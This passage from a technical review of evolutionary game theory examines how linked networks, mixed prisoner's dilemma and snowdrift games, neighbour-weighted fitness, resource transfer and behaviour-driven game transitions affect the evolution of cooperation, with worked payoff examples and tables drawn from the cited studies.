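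The 2018 model of Xia and colleagues shares strategies instead of earnings but has the same pattern of a gain and a smaller loss, so the pattern is weak evidence that sharing earnings in particular has an effect. Some later models combine two links, which makes the causes even harder to separate. For instance, *Individual diversity between interdependent networks promotes the evolution of cooperation* uses a public goods game in which earnings are linked and, for some players, the networks themselves are linked too.

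The snowdrift network's loss probably comes from being paired with a harsher game. When both networks play the snowdrift game, sharing earnings raises cooperation. Wang, Szolnoki and Perc found this for two-player games, and Wang, Guo and colleagues found it for larger groups in *Utility coupling promotes cooperation in multiplayer snowdrift game*.

### When linked networks drift apart

Two networks can also end up with different levels of cooperation even when they play the same game under the same rules. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, because chance alone determines which network becomes more cooperative. In Jin and Wang's model, it begins at about α = 0.5, above which a partner's earnings count for more than a player's own.

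At α = 0.9 and temptations slightly above 1, one lattice usually reached full cooperation while the other kept a mixture of cooperators and defectors. Three kinds of region formed first: those where both partners cooperated, those where only the player on the first lattice did, and those where only the player on the second did. One of the last two kinds eventually died out. At higher temptations, the difference between the lattices gradually disappeared.

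Shared earnings can produce this result because they reward whichever strategy is opposite a successful cluster. At α = 0.9, a defector who earns nothing but whose partner earns 4 has a success of 3.6, while a cooperator who earns 3 but whose partner earns nothing has a success of 0.3. Defectors can therefore persist opposite a cluster of cooperators on the other lattice.

Once everyone on one lattice cooperates, there is no defector left to copy, so the lattice stays that way. All its players then earn 4, which adds the same amount to everyone's success on the other lattice and cancels out of every comparison. The remaining differences are 1 − α times their usual size, so the other lattice evolves like an isolated one with noise K/(1 − α), which in this example is 1 instead of 0.1. A very strong link can thus leave one network unresponsive to the other. At α = 1, own earnings do not count,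 and each copying attempt has a 50% chance of success, as noted in *The structure and dynamics of multilayer networks* (2014).

If players add α times the other network's earnings to their own, and α is at most 1, the other network's earnings never get more than half of the total weight. This may be why Wang, Lu and colleagues found that their two lattices had equal levels of cooperation at every α they tried.

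The rule that links two networks can also weight their earnings unequally. In *Evolution of public cooperation on interdependent networks*, Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2012) gave both partners the same success, a weighted sum of their earnings in a public goods game. When earnings on lattice B had a weight of 99% and those on lattice A 1%, B behaved almost like an isolated lattice. At r/5 = 0.76, defectors dominated B, but cooperators took over A completely.

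On A, a defector's gains from exploiting its neighbours barely affected its success, so defectors spread much more slowly. Cooperators also spread more slowly, but this hurt them less because their clusters take time to form anyway, whereas defectors benefit most from invading the random starting population quickly. Total cooperation across both lattices was higher than on an isolated lattice whenever the two strategies could coexist.

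With equal weights, however, both lattices behaved almost exactly like an isolated one. The rule is then the same as Jin and Wang's at α = 0.5, yet they found that cooperation rose as α approached that value. The two models differ in both the game and the noise (K = 0.5 instead of 0.1), and neither paper tests which difference matters. Sharing earnings equally therefore does not reliably promote cooperation.

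### Cooperation between two species

Symmetry breaking does not require shared earnings. *Spontaneous symmetry breaking of cooperation between species* (Hauert and Szabó, 2024) models exchanges such as those between plants and pollinating insects. Each species lives on its own lattice. Its members play only with the other species but compete for space only with their own, which has the same effect as copying within the group. In the terms used for encounters, κ is 1, but every player meets a fixed local set of five players on the other lattice.

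They play a donation game, and in well-mixed populations cooperators die out in both species if helping has any cost at all. On lattices with K = 0.1, the outcome depends on the cost as a share of the benefit:

| Cost as a share of the benefit | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Above 0.0228 | Cooperators die out in both species |
| 0.0022 to 0.0228 | Both species have the same share of cooperators |
| 0.0004 to 0.0022 | One species cooperates more than the other |
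| 0 to 0.0004 | Usually one species ends up all cooperators and the other all defectors |

Near the upper limit, cooperators survive in clusters that match almost perfectly across the lattices, as in interdependent network reciprocity. Cooperators in one species receive benefits only if cooperators are opposite them in the other. The upper limit is close to the limit of 0.0261 for a single species on one lattice, so having to cooperate with another species makes survival only slightly harder.

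Surprisingly, the difference in cooperation between the species grows as cooperators give up less to help. Regions where only one species cooperates invade regions where both do, because defectors there receive the benefit without helping in return. Regions of mutual defection then replace the one-sided ones, since the exploited cooperators get nothing back. Small clusters of mutual cooperators invade the defectors, and the cycle begins again. If one species already has more cooperators, a growing cluster of mutual cooperators is more likely to meet defectors of the other species, which increases the difference.

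In the range where the species differ, about half of all individuals across both species cooperate. At still lower costs, bursts of mutual defection grow until they can cover a whole lattice, and one species usually ends up permanently exploiting the other. All of this happens in very mild dilemmas. With R = 1, a cost of 0.0022 corresponds to a T of about 1.0022, far below the temptations in most studies of linked networks.

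The same symmetry breaking can also appear on a single lattice. In *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices* (Hauert and Szabó, 2025), players play with their nearest neighbours but compete with their second-nearest ones. This divides the lattice like a chessboard, so players on white squares play only with those on black squares and compete only with others on white. The symmetry breaking depends on players competing with a different set of individuals from the one they play with.

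### Both games on both networks

In *Multi-games on interdependent networks and the evolution of cooperation*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2018) linked two networks and randomly divided the players on both into a prisoner's dilemma group and a snowdrift group. Players' success depended on earnings from both networks, weighted unequally.

Increasing σ within a certain range raised cooperation on both networks. Increasing the difference in weights also did so up to a point, but a stronger bias favoured the main network and held back cooperation on the other. This resembles the 2012 public goods model, where the benefits were just as unevenly divided.

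Having more snowdrift players on a network raised cooperation there, regardless of how players on the other network were divided between the games. A larger σ also promotes cooperation when both games share a single lattice, so these two effects probably come more from the mixture of games within each network than from the link. The uneven division of the benefits clearly comes from the link.

*Multigames with voluntary participation on interdependent networks and the evolution of cooperation* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) lets players go it alone instead of cooperating or defecting. Mixing the games and biasing the weights still promoted cooperation, but only when the temptation to defect was lower.

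## Linking players to their neighbours' earnings

A player's success can also depend on its neighbours' earnings. In the mixed lattice of Sun and colleagues, if a player earns less than its neighbours' average, that average counts towards its success with weight μ. The success of all other players is measured by their own earnings alone.

A strong link of this kind brings both groups close to full cooperation and nearly removes the difference between them. But it also works when everyone plays the same game, and a weak link (μ = 0.2) does not let cooperators survive at higher temptations. In the same model, successful players also take resources from the neighbours they convert, which does raise the temptation at which cooperators die out.

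### One defector among cooperators

Suppose everyone plays the prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.1 and σ = 0.2, and all but one player cooperate. The defector earns 4 × 1.1 = 4.4. A cooperator beside it has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. Those three neighbours earn 4 each and the defector earns 4.4, so the cooperator's neighbours average 4.1, and the link raises its success. The defector's success stays at 4.4, because its neighbours all earn only 2.8.

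| μ | Cooperator's success | Defector's lead | Chance that the defector copies the cooperator, if it compares itself with it (K = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 1.6 | less than 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 3.45 | 0.95 | less than 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 3.84 | 0.56 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 4.7% |

Even at μ = 1 the defector stays ahead, and a cooperator who compares itself with the defector copies it 95% of the time. The link makes a bigger difference once the defector has converted a neighbour. The two defectors then have three cooperating neighbours each and earn 3.3. The six cooperators around them still earn 2.8, but the average among their own neighbours is about 3.8 for the two at the ends of the pair and 3.5 for the four along its sides. At μ = 1, all six are therefore ahead of the defectors, and one of the defectors will usually switch back to cooperation. Without the link, the defectors would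 be ahead by 0.5 and would usually keep spreading.

A weak link does not have this effect. The cooperators at the ends of the pair overtake the defectors only when μ is above about 0.49, and those along the sides only when it is above about 0.69.

The link can also help defectors. Along a straight border between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator earns 2.8 and the defector opposite earns 1.1. The cooperator earns more than its neighbours' average, so its success stays at 2.8, while the defector's rises to 1.25 at μ = 1. This shrinks the cooperator's lead from 1.7 to 1.55, which makes almost no difference when K = 0.1. Cooperators gain from the link mainly where defectors are exploiting them and other cooperators nearby are doing well.

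In a well-mixed population, no one has better neighbours than anyone else. If x is the share of cooperators and everyone plays the prisoner's dilemma, the link multiplies defectors' average lead by 1 − μ(1 − x). This factor is positive as long as any cooperators remain, so cooperators still die out, but more slowly.

### Cooperation in the two groups

Sun and colleagues ran the model on lattices of 40,000 to 360,000 players with K = 0.1, usually with half the players in each group. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, and they averaged the share of cooperators over the last 10,000 steps and over 50 runs. Unless they state otherwise, the runs also included resource transfer, in which every player starts with one unit of resources and takes 10% of a neighbour's resources whenever it passes its strategy to that neighbour.

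They plot the shares of cooperators without listing them, but their tables of average success make it possible to estimate them. The average for all cooperators lies between the averages for the cooperators in each group, and its position shows how the cooperators are divided between the groups. The same calculation for defectors, together with the equal size of the groups, gives the share of cooperators in each. With T = 1.1 and σ = 0.2, the approximate values are:

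| μ | Cooperators, snowdrift group | Cooperators, prisoner's dilemma group | Cooperators overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 40% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 46% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 63% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| 1 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The first row needed a different calculation because the table contains a mistake. At μ = 0, the figures for all defectors are identical to those for prisoner's dilemma cooperators, ending at 2.54. But snowdrift defectors averaged 1.32 and prisoner's dilemma defectors 1.48, so the average for all defectors must lie between those values. The preprint and the published version contain the same mistake. It does not change the conclusion that cooperators did better than defectors, because cooperators averaged 2.95.

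At μ = 0, success equals earnings, so the number of cooperating neighbours players had can be calculated from it. Snowdrift cooperators had about 3.0 cooperating neighbours and prisoner's dilemma cooperators 2.8, while defectors had only 1.2 to 1.35. If strategies were scattered at random, each group would average about 2.2. Cooperators therefore formed clusters even without the link. Each pair of neighbours with different strategies counts once for the cooperator and once for the defector, so the shares in the first row can also be calculated.

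The link also speeds up the recovery of cooperation. At μ = 0 and μ = 0.2, cooperators declined for about ten steps while defectors exploited the random starting population. The cooperators then formed clusters and recovered, peaking after about 500 steps. At μ = 1, the average success of cooperators was already 3.95 after 50 steps, close to the 4 that everyone earns under full cooperation.

Sun and colleagues also conclude that μ improves the success of all players. Part of this improvement is built into the model, because the rule never lowers anyone's success. Defectors' average success rose to about 3.2 at μ = 1, but some of that was neighbours' earnings that the rule credited to them. Actual earnings did rise for the population as a whole, since nearly everyone was cooperating.

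Increasing the difference between the games helped both groups too. These are estimates for μ = 0.2 and T = 1.1:

| σ | Cooperators, snowdrift group | Cooperators, prisoner's dilemma group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 63% |
| 1 | 97% | 81% |

Prisoner's dilemma players cooperated more as σ rose, even though they lost more when exploited. As in other mixtures on a lattice, they benefited from having snowdrift cooperators as neighbours. When the snowdrift group made up only a small part of the population, cooperators died out at μ = 0.2 for almost every σ, because the weak link could not make up for the shortage of snowdrift players.

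With a stronger link, cooperation still falls as the temptation T rises. At μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, cooperators made up 91% of the snowdrift group and 64% of the prisoner's dilemma group at T = 1.1. These shares fell to 51% and 18% at T = 1.5, and to 18% and 6% at T = 1.7.

### Why the groups become alike

At μ = 1, the one payoff that differs between the two games no longer affects the success of a player who earns less than its neighbours' average. In the example of the lone defector, a cooperator beside it would earn 3.2 in the snowdrift game instead of 2.8. Both figures are below the neighbours' average of 4.1, so at μ = 1 the cooperator's success is 4.1 in either game.

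The effect is even clearer for a cooperator surrounded by defectors. It earns 0.8 in the snowdrift game and −0.8 in the prisoner's dilemma, while each of its neighbours earns 1.1. At μ = 1, its success is 1.1 in either game, the same as that of the defectors around it. More generally, if cooperators from the two groups are in the same position and both earn less than their neighbours' average, their success differs by 2σ(1 − μ) for each defecting neighbour.

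σ still has some effect under the link, because neighbours' earnings include their own payoffs against defectors, and players who earn more than their neighbours' average keep their full earnings. A successful snowdrift cooperator can therefore still lead other players at μ = 1.

Anything that promotes cooperation would cause some of the narrowing between the groups, because two groups near 100% cooperation cannot differ much. The odds of cooperating (the number of cooperators per defector) are a better measure of the difference. At μ = 0, the odds were about 3.3 times as high in the snowdrift group as in the prisoner's dilemma group. The ratio was 3.2 at μ = 0.2, 2.8 at μ = 0.5 and 1.9 at μ = 0.8, so the groups did become more alike, but mostly at high values of μ.

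Sun and colleagues also tested the link on a random network and on a small-world network, in which most connections are between nearby players but some reach far across the network. On both networks, increasing μ raised cooperation and the extinction threshold. On the random network, cooperators survived at every temptation tested once μ reached 0.6. Sun and colleagues report that cooperation on the small-world network increased at about T = 1.375 for every μ, but they do not explain why.

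### The same rule with only one game

None of the basic effects of μ require the second game. When Sun and colleagues set σ = 0, so that everyone played the weak prisoner's dilemma, about 30% of players cooperated at μ = 0 even when the temptation T was very small, and cooperation soon disappeared as T rose. At μ = 1, cooperators were still in the majority at T = 1.4. Jin, Shen and colleagues had already used the same rule in a single game in *Incorporating dominant environment into individual fitness promotes cooperation* (2017), and also found that cooperation increased with the weight on neighbours' earnings.

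An older model includes the rule as a special case. Wang, Murks and colleagues (2011), in *Coveting thy neighbors fitness as a means to resolve social dilemmas*, compare each player's own earnings with its neighbours' average and define

success = (0.5 + u) × the higher of the two + (0.5 − u) × the lower

At u = 0.5, a player's success is the higher of the two figures, which is the μ rule at μ = 1. At u = 0, success is halfway between the two figures for everyone, including players who earn more than their neighbours. In the weak prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice with K = 0.1, the extinction threshold fell from 1.82 at u = 0 to 1.42 at u = 0.5. Even the lower value is far above the threshold of about 1.04 for an ordinary lattice. The μ rule at full strength can therefore help cooperators a great deal without a second game or resource transfer, but they do better still if successful players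 also pool their earnings.

Pooling by successful players works because it lowers defectors' success more than cooperators'. In the weak prisoner's dilemma at T = 1.5, a defector surrounded by cooperators earns 6, but the neighbours it exploits earn only 3, so averaging the two figures lowers its success to 4.5. A cooperator on a straight border earns 3 and its neighbours average about 2.9, so pooling barely affects it. Cooperators also get back part of the help they give, because their neighbours' earnings count towards their own success.

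The 2011 paper concludes that relying too heavily on neighbours' earnings is not the best way to promote cooperation. But raising u makes players who earn less than their neighbours rely more on their neighbours' earnings, and it also makes players who earn more stop pooling. Jin and colleagues' result suggests that the first change helps cooperation, so the lower threshold probably comes from the second.

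Wang, Du and colleagues (2010), in *Integrating neighborhoods in the evaluation of fitness promotes cooperation*, provide more evidence for this explanation. Everyone in their model pools, whether they earn more or less than their neighbours:

success = (1 − u) × own earnings + u × neighbours' average

At T = 1.2, cooperators died out at u = 0, survived in small clusters at u = 0.2, outnumbered defectors at u = 0.4 and took over completely at u = 0.6. At u = 0.8 and above, defectors died out even at T = 2. A weight of 0.5 in this model is the same as u = 0 in the 2011 model, where cooperators die out at T = 1.82. Equal weighting is therefore the best choice only among the rules in the 2011 paper, none of which lets a player's success depend more on the lower figure. Cooperation rises further if successful players rely mostly on their neighbours' earnings.

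In the example with T = 1.1 and σ = 0.2, if every player had a weight of 1, the lone defector would have a success of 2.8 and the cooperators beside it 4.1. The defector would trail by 1.3, whereas it leads by 0.3 under the μ rule. Sun and colleagues do not test a version in which successful players pool, though this might support more cooperation in their two groups too.

The benefit also depends on players having few neighbours. Wang and colleagues found in 2011 that the difference between u = 0 and u = 0.5 became marginal when each player had 24 neighbours instead of four. Larger neighbourhoods overlap more and bring the population closer to well-mixed, where the link cannot keep cooperators from dying out in the prisoner's dilemma. Pooling also raised cooperation in the snowdrift game, but generally by less than in the prisoner's dilemma.

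### What resource transfer adds

In Sun and colleagues' model, a player's resources determine how easily it can pass on its strategy. When a player tries to convert a neighbour, its chance of success is

own resources × 1/(1 + exp(−β × its lead in success))

A player with one unit of resources converts a neighbour according to the ordinary Fermi rule. If both players are equally successful, the chance of conversion is 5% for a player with 0.1 units, 50% with one unit and 100% with two or more. A conversion also moves 10% of the neighbour's resources to the player who made it, so that player can convert others more easily.

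Sun and colleagues compared runs with and without each mechanism at σ = 0.2:

| | Extinction threshold at μ = 0 | Extinction threshold at μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without resource transfer | about 1.225 | about 1.225 |
| With resource transfer | about 1.325 | about 1.325 |

They conclude that both mechanisms raise the threshold, but in this comparison only resource transfer does. The link raised the share of cooperators at temptations where they could already survive, but it did not help them survive at higher ones. The example of the lone defector suggests why. At μ = 0.2, the defector's lead falls from 1.6 to 1.34, but neighbours still copy it almost every time.

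The results at σ = 0 and on the other networks show that a stronger link raises the threshold, so the claim is correct for large μ but not for the value used in the direct comparison. Many of the other simulations also combined resource transfer with the link, so their high levels of cooperation do not measure the effect of μ alone.

Resource transfer can also occur within a single game. Luo and Jiang (2017), in *Coevolving allocation of resources and cooperation in spatial evolutionary games*, added limited resources to a prisoner's dilemma and found that they promoted cooperation. Cooperators tended to hold more resources than defectors.

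In an earlier model, such a process helped cooperators even though everyone started out equal. Szolnoki and Perc (2008), in *Coevolution of teaching activity promotes cooperation*, gave all players the same low influence, a number that multiplies their chance of passing on a strategy. Each time a player converted a neighbour, its influence rose by a fixed amount. Influence stopped changing once the first player reached the maximum, usually after about 100 steps, while strategies continued to evolve.

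At T = 1.05 and K = 0.1, cooperators died out if influence never changed. They survived when influence rose by a suitable amount, and the best increase was about 7% of the maximum. Much smaller increases left players too similar, while much larger ones stopped the process so early that only a few players had gained any influence. The best increase produced a wide range of influence, with many players near the bottom and progressively fewer towards the top.

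As with unequal stakes, having followers helps influential cooperators and hurts influential defectors. This can happen even when the rule for gaining influence does not favour cooperators. *Promoting cooperation in social dilemmas via simple coevolutionary rules* (2008) reports that increasing the influence of defectors alone eventually promoted cooperation more than increasing that of cooperators alone. The final distribution of influence mattered most.

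This is a likely reason why resource transfer raises the threshold in the multigame. Snowdrift players already have an advantage as cooperators, and converting their neighbours gives them more influence. An important difference between the two models is that Szolnoki and Perc's players gain influence without taking it from anyone, whereas any resources a player gains are lost by another.

### Who ends up with the resources

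At T = 1.1 and μ = σ = 0.5, the final distribution of resources among 40,000 players was extremely unequal:

| Resources held by a player | Share of players | Share of all resources | Cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.1 units | 73% | less than 0.1% | 76% |
| 0.1 to 2 units | 8% | 7% | 41% |
| More than 2 units | 19% | 93% | 98% |

In the paper's text, the poorest class is about 60% of players and holds about 1% of the resources. The table gives 73% and less than 0.1% in both the preprint and the published version, so the inequality was greater than the text suggests.

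Players in the poorest class held an average of about 0.001 units. Even when they were far more successful than a neighbour, they had only about a 0.1% chance of converting that neighbour on each attempt. Nearly three-quarters of the population could therefore adopt strategies but hardly ever pass them on, so a richer minority determined how strategies spread.

Almost all of those richer players cooperated. So did about 76% of the poorest players, but only 29% of those who had between 0.1 and 0.8 units. Sun and colleagues' statement that cooperation rises with resources is therefore true only if the poorest class is left out.

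In this example, the snowdrift group made up half the population but held about 72% of all resources. Its members averaged 1.45 units, compared with 0.55 in the prisoner's dilemma group. In a snapshot at the same settings, rich snowdrift cooperators were mainly inside clusters, while poor prisoner's dilemma cooperators were mostly along the edges, where defectors could exploit them.

Within the prisoner's dilemma group, the relation between wealth and cooperation could reverse when σ was large, with poorer members cooperating more than richer ones. Sun and colleagues explain that cooperators in this group struggle to spread their strategy and often lose resources when others convert them, while defectors gain them more easily.

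Increasing μ reduced the resource gap between the groups and inequality among individuals. The link puts prisoner's dilemma cooperators at less of a disadvantage in conversion attempts, so fewer resources should flow from their group to the snowdrift group. Sun and colleagues then guaranteed each player at least 0.1 units, at μ = 0.5, σ = 0.2 and T = 1.1. This reduced the number of very rich players and raised cooperation among the better-off players in both groups.

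Unequal influence supports cooperation, and a minimum guarantee supports it further. The two are compatible because a guarantee of 0.1 units still leaves large differences between players. With 0.1 units, a player who is clearly more successful than a neighbour has about a 10% chance of converting them, a hundred times the chance of a player with 0.001 units. Successful cooperators who have lost their resources can therefore start spreading cooperation again, while rich cooperators remain influential.

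Too high a guarantee could remove the differences that make leaders possible. Sun and colleagues tested only one guarantee level, but Luo and Jiang found an optimal level in a single prisoner's dilemma, and it raised cooperation more than resource transfer alone did.

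## Games and links that change over time

In most of the models described so far, players keep one payoff table permanently or draw a new one at random, and the coupling parameter stays constant. μ stays constant even in the rule that Sun and colleagues call adaptive. Games and links can also change in response to what players earn or do. A successful player may face less temptation to defect or gain a link to another network, and two players who cooperate may play a more rewarding game next time.

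Cooperation may rise in such a model simply because the milder game becomes more common, in which case a fixed mixture in the same proportions would have raised it as much. It may also rise because the change comes where or when it helps cooperators most. Both happen, and feedback can also reduce cooperation.

### Less temptation for the successful

Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Coevolutionary success-driven multigames*, start from the idea that a rich passenger has less reason than a poor one to travel without a ticket. Everyone in their model plays the weak prisoner's dilemma. Players who earned more than a threshold in the last round have a temptation of only 1.01 in the next, and the rest have the usual T. The threshold is H times the average number of neighbours, so on a square lattice it is 2 when H = 0.5.

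The lower the threshold, the higher the temptation at which cooperators survived. At T = 1.3 on a square lattice, they died out at H = 0.75 and H = 1 but not at sufficiently low thresholds. The threshold determines which defectors get the lower temptation:

| H | Earnings needed | Defectors with the lower temptation at T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | More than 2 | Those with at least two cooperating neighbours |
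| 0.75 | More than 3 | Those with at least three |
| 1 | More than 4 | Those with four |

Szolnoki and Perc started some simulations with straight stripes of cooperators and defectors. Cooperators advanced at first whatever the threshold, since straight borders favour them. Once the borders became ragged, cooperators kept advancing at low thresholds, but defectors pushed them back at high ones.

At the corners of ragged borders, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns 2, while a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 2.6. With K = 0.1, a cooperator that compares itself with that defector switches to defection 99.8% of the time. With the lower temptation, the defector earns 2.02 and the cooperator switches 55% of the time. A threshold of H = 0.5 weakens these defectors, but H = 0.75 does not.

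Szolnoki and Perc argue that a lower average temptation cannot explain the result, because only a minority of players had the lower value at H = 0.5. That count understates the change, because temptation matters only to defectors with cooperators around them, and those with the most cooperators around them are the ones who pass the threshold. Cooperators need the milder game here, but it probably helps them more than it would if the same number of players were chosen at random to play it.

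Scale-free networks have no clear borders, and the threshold matters there for a different reason. It affects players with a middling number of neighbours, who pass strategies from the hubs to the many players with few neighbours. The hubs themselves earn so much that they have the lower temptation at almost any threshold. At T = 1.5, cooperators took over at every threshold, but much faster at H = 1, which weakens defectors with a middling number of neighbours, than at H = 50.

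Szolnoki and Perc also reversed the rule, giving the lower temptation to players below the threshold. This raised cooperation on scale-free networks about as much as the original rule did, and they conclude that the details of the rule are secondary. But when the threshold is high, the reversed rule gives nearly everyone the lower temptation, which could raise cooperation even without the feedback.

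### Switching to another game

Players can also switch between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. In the lattice model of *Promotion of cooperation in a co-evolutionary pragmatic agent multigame environment* (2025), successful players keep their current view of the game and unsuccessful players adopt the other view. When at least half the players started with the snowdrift view, cooperation became dominant even if only about 20% cooperated at first. With the same initial share of cooperators but only 10% snowdrift players, the final level of cooperation was lower.

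Fixed mixtures also produce more cooperation when they contain more snowdrift players, so these results do not show that switching games itself helps. It might plausibly help if success depends on earnings, because cooperators who are losing would tend to move to snowdrift, the milder game, and stay there once they did better. The right comparison would be a fixed mixture with the same final shares of the two games.

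In *Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments*, Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2023) let players copy each other's games as well as strategies. Each player has its own payoff table, and each pair plays twice, once with each player's table. R + T is the same in all tables, and so is S + P. Without this restriction, the whole population ends up with whichever table has the largest total payoff.

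The restriction means that a table with a high R has a low T, and one with a high P has a low S. Among cooperators, players with a high R earn the most, so tables with a low T spread. Among defectors, tables with a high P spread, and these give a low payoff to anyone who cooperates alone. The stag hunt has both a high R and a high P, so it can do well in either setting. In lattice simulations that began with 20% cooperators, the snowdrift game, which has neither, always died out, and the stag hunt usually became the most common game.

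The game that protects cooperators in most models of linked groups therefore disappears when players copy the games of more successful players. Cooperation can still survive, but it depends more on the starting conditions. In a well-mixed population with fixed games, about half the players cooperated regardless of how many did so at the start. When players also copied games often, whichever strategy began in the majority tended to take over. Cooperative games spread largely because cooperation was already common, and the two then reinforced each other.

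On networks, a few cooperators were enough for cooperation to spread. When players considered copying a game in only 10% of updates, cooperators took over a nearly regular lattice whatever their starting share. On scale-free networks, three cooperators among 2,500 players grew to about 2,000 if they started on the hubs.

### Links that players gain and lose

When researchers assign links between two networks at random, cooperation is highest if about half the players are linked. Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Self-organization towards optimally interdependent networks by means of coevolution*, asked whether this level of linking could emerge by itself. They started with two square lattices that had no links between them. Players on both lattices play the weak prisoner's dilemma, so no milder game can become more common.

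As in Szolnoki and Perc's 2008 model, passing on a strategy raises a player's influence by a fixed step, which makes its next attempt more likely to succeed. Here a failed attempt also lowers influence by the same amount. Influence ranges from 0.01, where everyone starts, to 1. Players whose influence reaches a set level gain a link to their partner on the other lattice, and half of the partner's earnings then count towards their success. They lose the link if their influence falls below that level.

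Under this rule, a player's influence rises on average only if it succeeds in more than half its attempts, which is impossible when its influence is below 0.5. With a step of 0.05, one success brings a player to 0.06, and its next attempt fails at least 94% of the time. In one set of runs with this step size, no player reached the 0.5 required for a link, so the lattices stayed separate. With a step of 0.4, two successes in a row bring a player to 0.81, where further success is likely, and the link makes it even more likely. Most players then end up with either very low or very high influence.

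Cooperation was highest when about half the players had links. This level occurs only when the step is large enough and the requirement for gaining a link is intermediate. Under the best conditions, cooperators survived beyond T = 1.3, compared with 1.036 on an isolated lattice and 1.18 in the 2008 model, which had no links.

Two further tests show that the links matter. When Wang and colleagues kept the changes in influence but gave the partner's earnings no weight, cooperators died out at T = 1.15 at every step size. When they linked players to random partners instead of those in the same position, cooperation rose less and required a larger step, because clusters on the two lattices no longer supported each other. As in other models with unequal influence, cooperators benefited more from high influence than defectors did.

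The feedback between success and links therefore raises cooperation well above what changing influence achieves alone. It is less clear whether links must keep changing once half the players have them, because Wang and colleagues did not compare their model with one that had the same differences in influence but permanent links.

### Better games after mutual cooperation

Games can also change in response to players' behaviour instead of their earnings. For comparison, Pi and colleagues study games that change for outside reasons, such as the seasons in a corn market. Under weak selection, only the average game matters, so varying between two games is never better than playing the better one, although which one is better may depend on how many players currently cooperate.

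Changing the game can help cooperation if the players' behaviour drives the change. In *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (Su, McAvoy and colleagues, 2019), each pair of neighbours plays one of two donation games. Cooperating costs c in both and gives the partner b₁ in the rich game or b₂ in the poor one. The pair plays the rich game next if both cooperate, and the poor one otherwise.

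Each step replaces only one player but updates every pair's game, so a pair nearly always plays the game that matches its current strategies. Two cooperators earn R = b₁ − c each. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator earns S = −c and the defector earns T = b₂. Two defectors earn P = 0. The changing games behave like a single game with fixed payoffs, in which a defector earns less from exploiting a cooperator than it would in the rich game.

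In a large network where everyone has k neighbours, who compete to fill the place of a player who dies, weak selection favours cooperators over defectors if

(k + 1)R + (k − 1)S > (k − 1)T + (k + 1)P

Inserting the four payoffs gives

b₁/c > k − (k − 1)(b₁ − b₂)/(2c)

If the two games are the same, the benefit must exceed k times the cost. With 100 neighbours and a difference of c between b₁ and b₂, the requirement falls from 100 to 50.5. Su and colleagues compared all the fixed rules for moving between two games:

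| Game after mutual cooperation | Game after one player cooperates | b₁ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | Rich | 100c |
| Rich | Poor | 50.5c |
| Poor | Rich | 150.5c |
| Poor | Poor | 101c |

Which game follows mutual defection makes almost no difference, since two defectors earn nothing in either game. Switching between the games in response to behaviour is far better for cooperation than always playing the rich game, so the gain cannot be explained by good games becoming more common. If players instead copy neighbours by the Fermi rule under weak selection, no single donation game favours cooperation, but transitions between games favour it when b₁ − b₂ exceeds 2c, however many neighbours players have.

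### Why the same rule can hinder cooperation

The benefit of transitions depends on who loses when the game gets worse. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to networks of any shape, the snowdrift game and a two-player public goods game. In the public goods game, each cooperator pays c to produce a benefit that both players share equally.

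They ask when a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of N players than it would be by chance, which is 1/N. Under weak selection the condition is

(S − P)η₂ + (T − P)(η₃ − η₁) + (R − S − T + P)(Λ − η₁) > 0

The terms η₁, η₂ and η₃ are average meeting times for two random walkers that start one, two or three random steps apart, and Λ is the corresponding time for three walkers. These times depend only on the network and measure how closely the strategies of nearby players are related.

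In a large well-mixed population, η₂ is about N/2, Λ − η₁ is about N/6, and η₃ − η₁ is too small to matter. The condition then becomes R + 2S > T + 2P. With the rich game after mutual cooperation and the poor game otherwise, it gives:

| Game | Two cooperators earn | Lone cooperator earns | Its defecting partner earns | Cooperation favoured if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | b₁ − c | −c | b₂ | b₁ − b₂ > 3c |
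| Public goods | b₁ − c | b₂/2 − c | b₂/2 | b₁ + b₂/2 > 3c |
| Snowdrift | b₁ − c/2 | b₂ − c | b₂ | b₁ + b₂ > 2.5c |

Reducing b₂ helps cooperation in the donation game because only the defector loses. In the other two games, a lone cooperator receives part or all of the benefit it produces, so reducing b₂ hurts it as well. Cooperators are rare at first, so they seldom meet each other and earn the reward for mutual cooperation.

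In the snowdrift game, transitions make cooperation harder than always playing the rich game but easier than always playing the poor one. Cooperation needs b₁ > 1.25c if everyone always plays the rich game. If b₂ is lower than b₁ by c, transitions raise the requirement to 1.75c, while always playing the poor game would raise it to 2.25c. In a large well-mixed population, transitions in the snowdrift game therefore have the same effect as replacing both benefits with their average. In the donation game, by contrast, transitions can favour cooperation when neither game would do so alone.

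Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast on networks. On a scale-free network with a difference of c, transitions lowered the required benefit in the donation game from 9.92c to 6.84c. In a large network of triangles that share one central player, the required benefit fell from 8c to 5.6c in the donation game but rose from 1.13c to 1.52c in the snowdrift game. The changes went in the same directions on five real networks, including a karate club and a group of dolphins, and in simulations with strong selection.

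The result also depends on the criterion for success. If the criterion is whether a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector, b₂ cancels out in the snowdrift game when everyone has the same number of neighbours, so the poorer game neither helps nor hinders cooperation. Lowering the cost after mutual cooperation, instead of raising the benefit, made cooperation harder in both the donation and snowdrift games, because lone cooperators still bore the higher cost.

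### When the whole population changes the game

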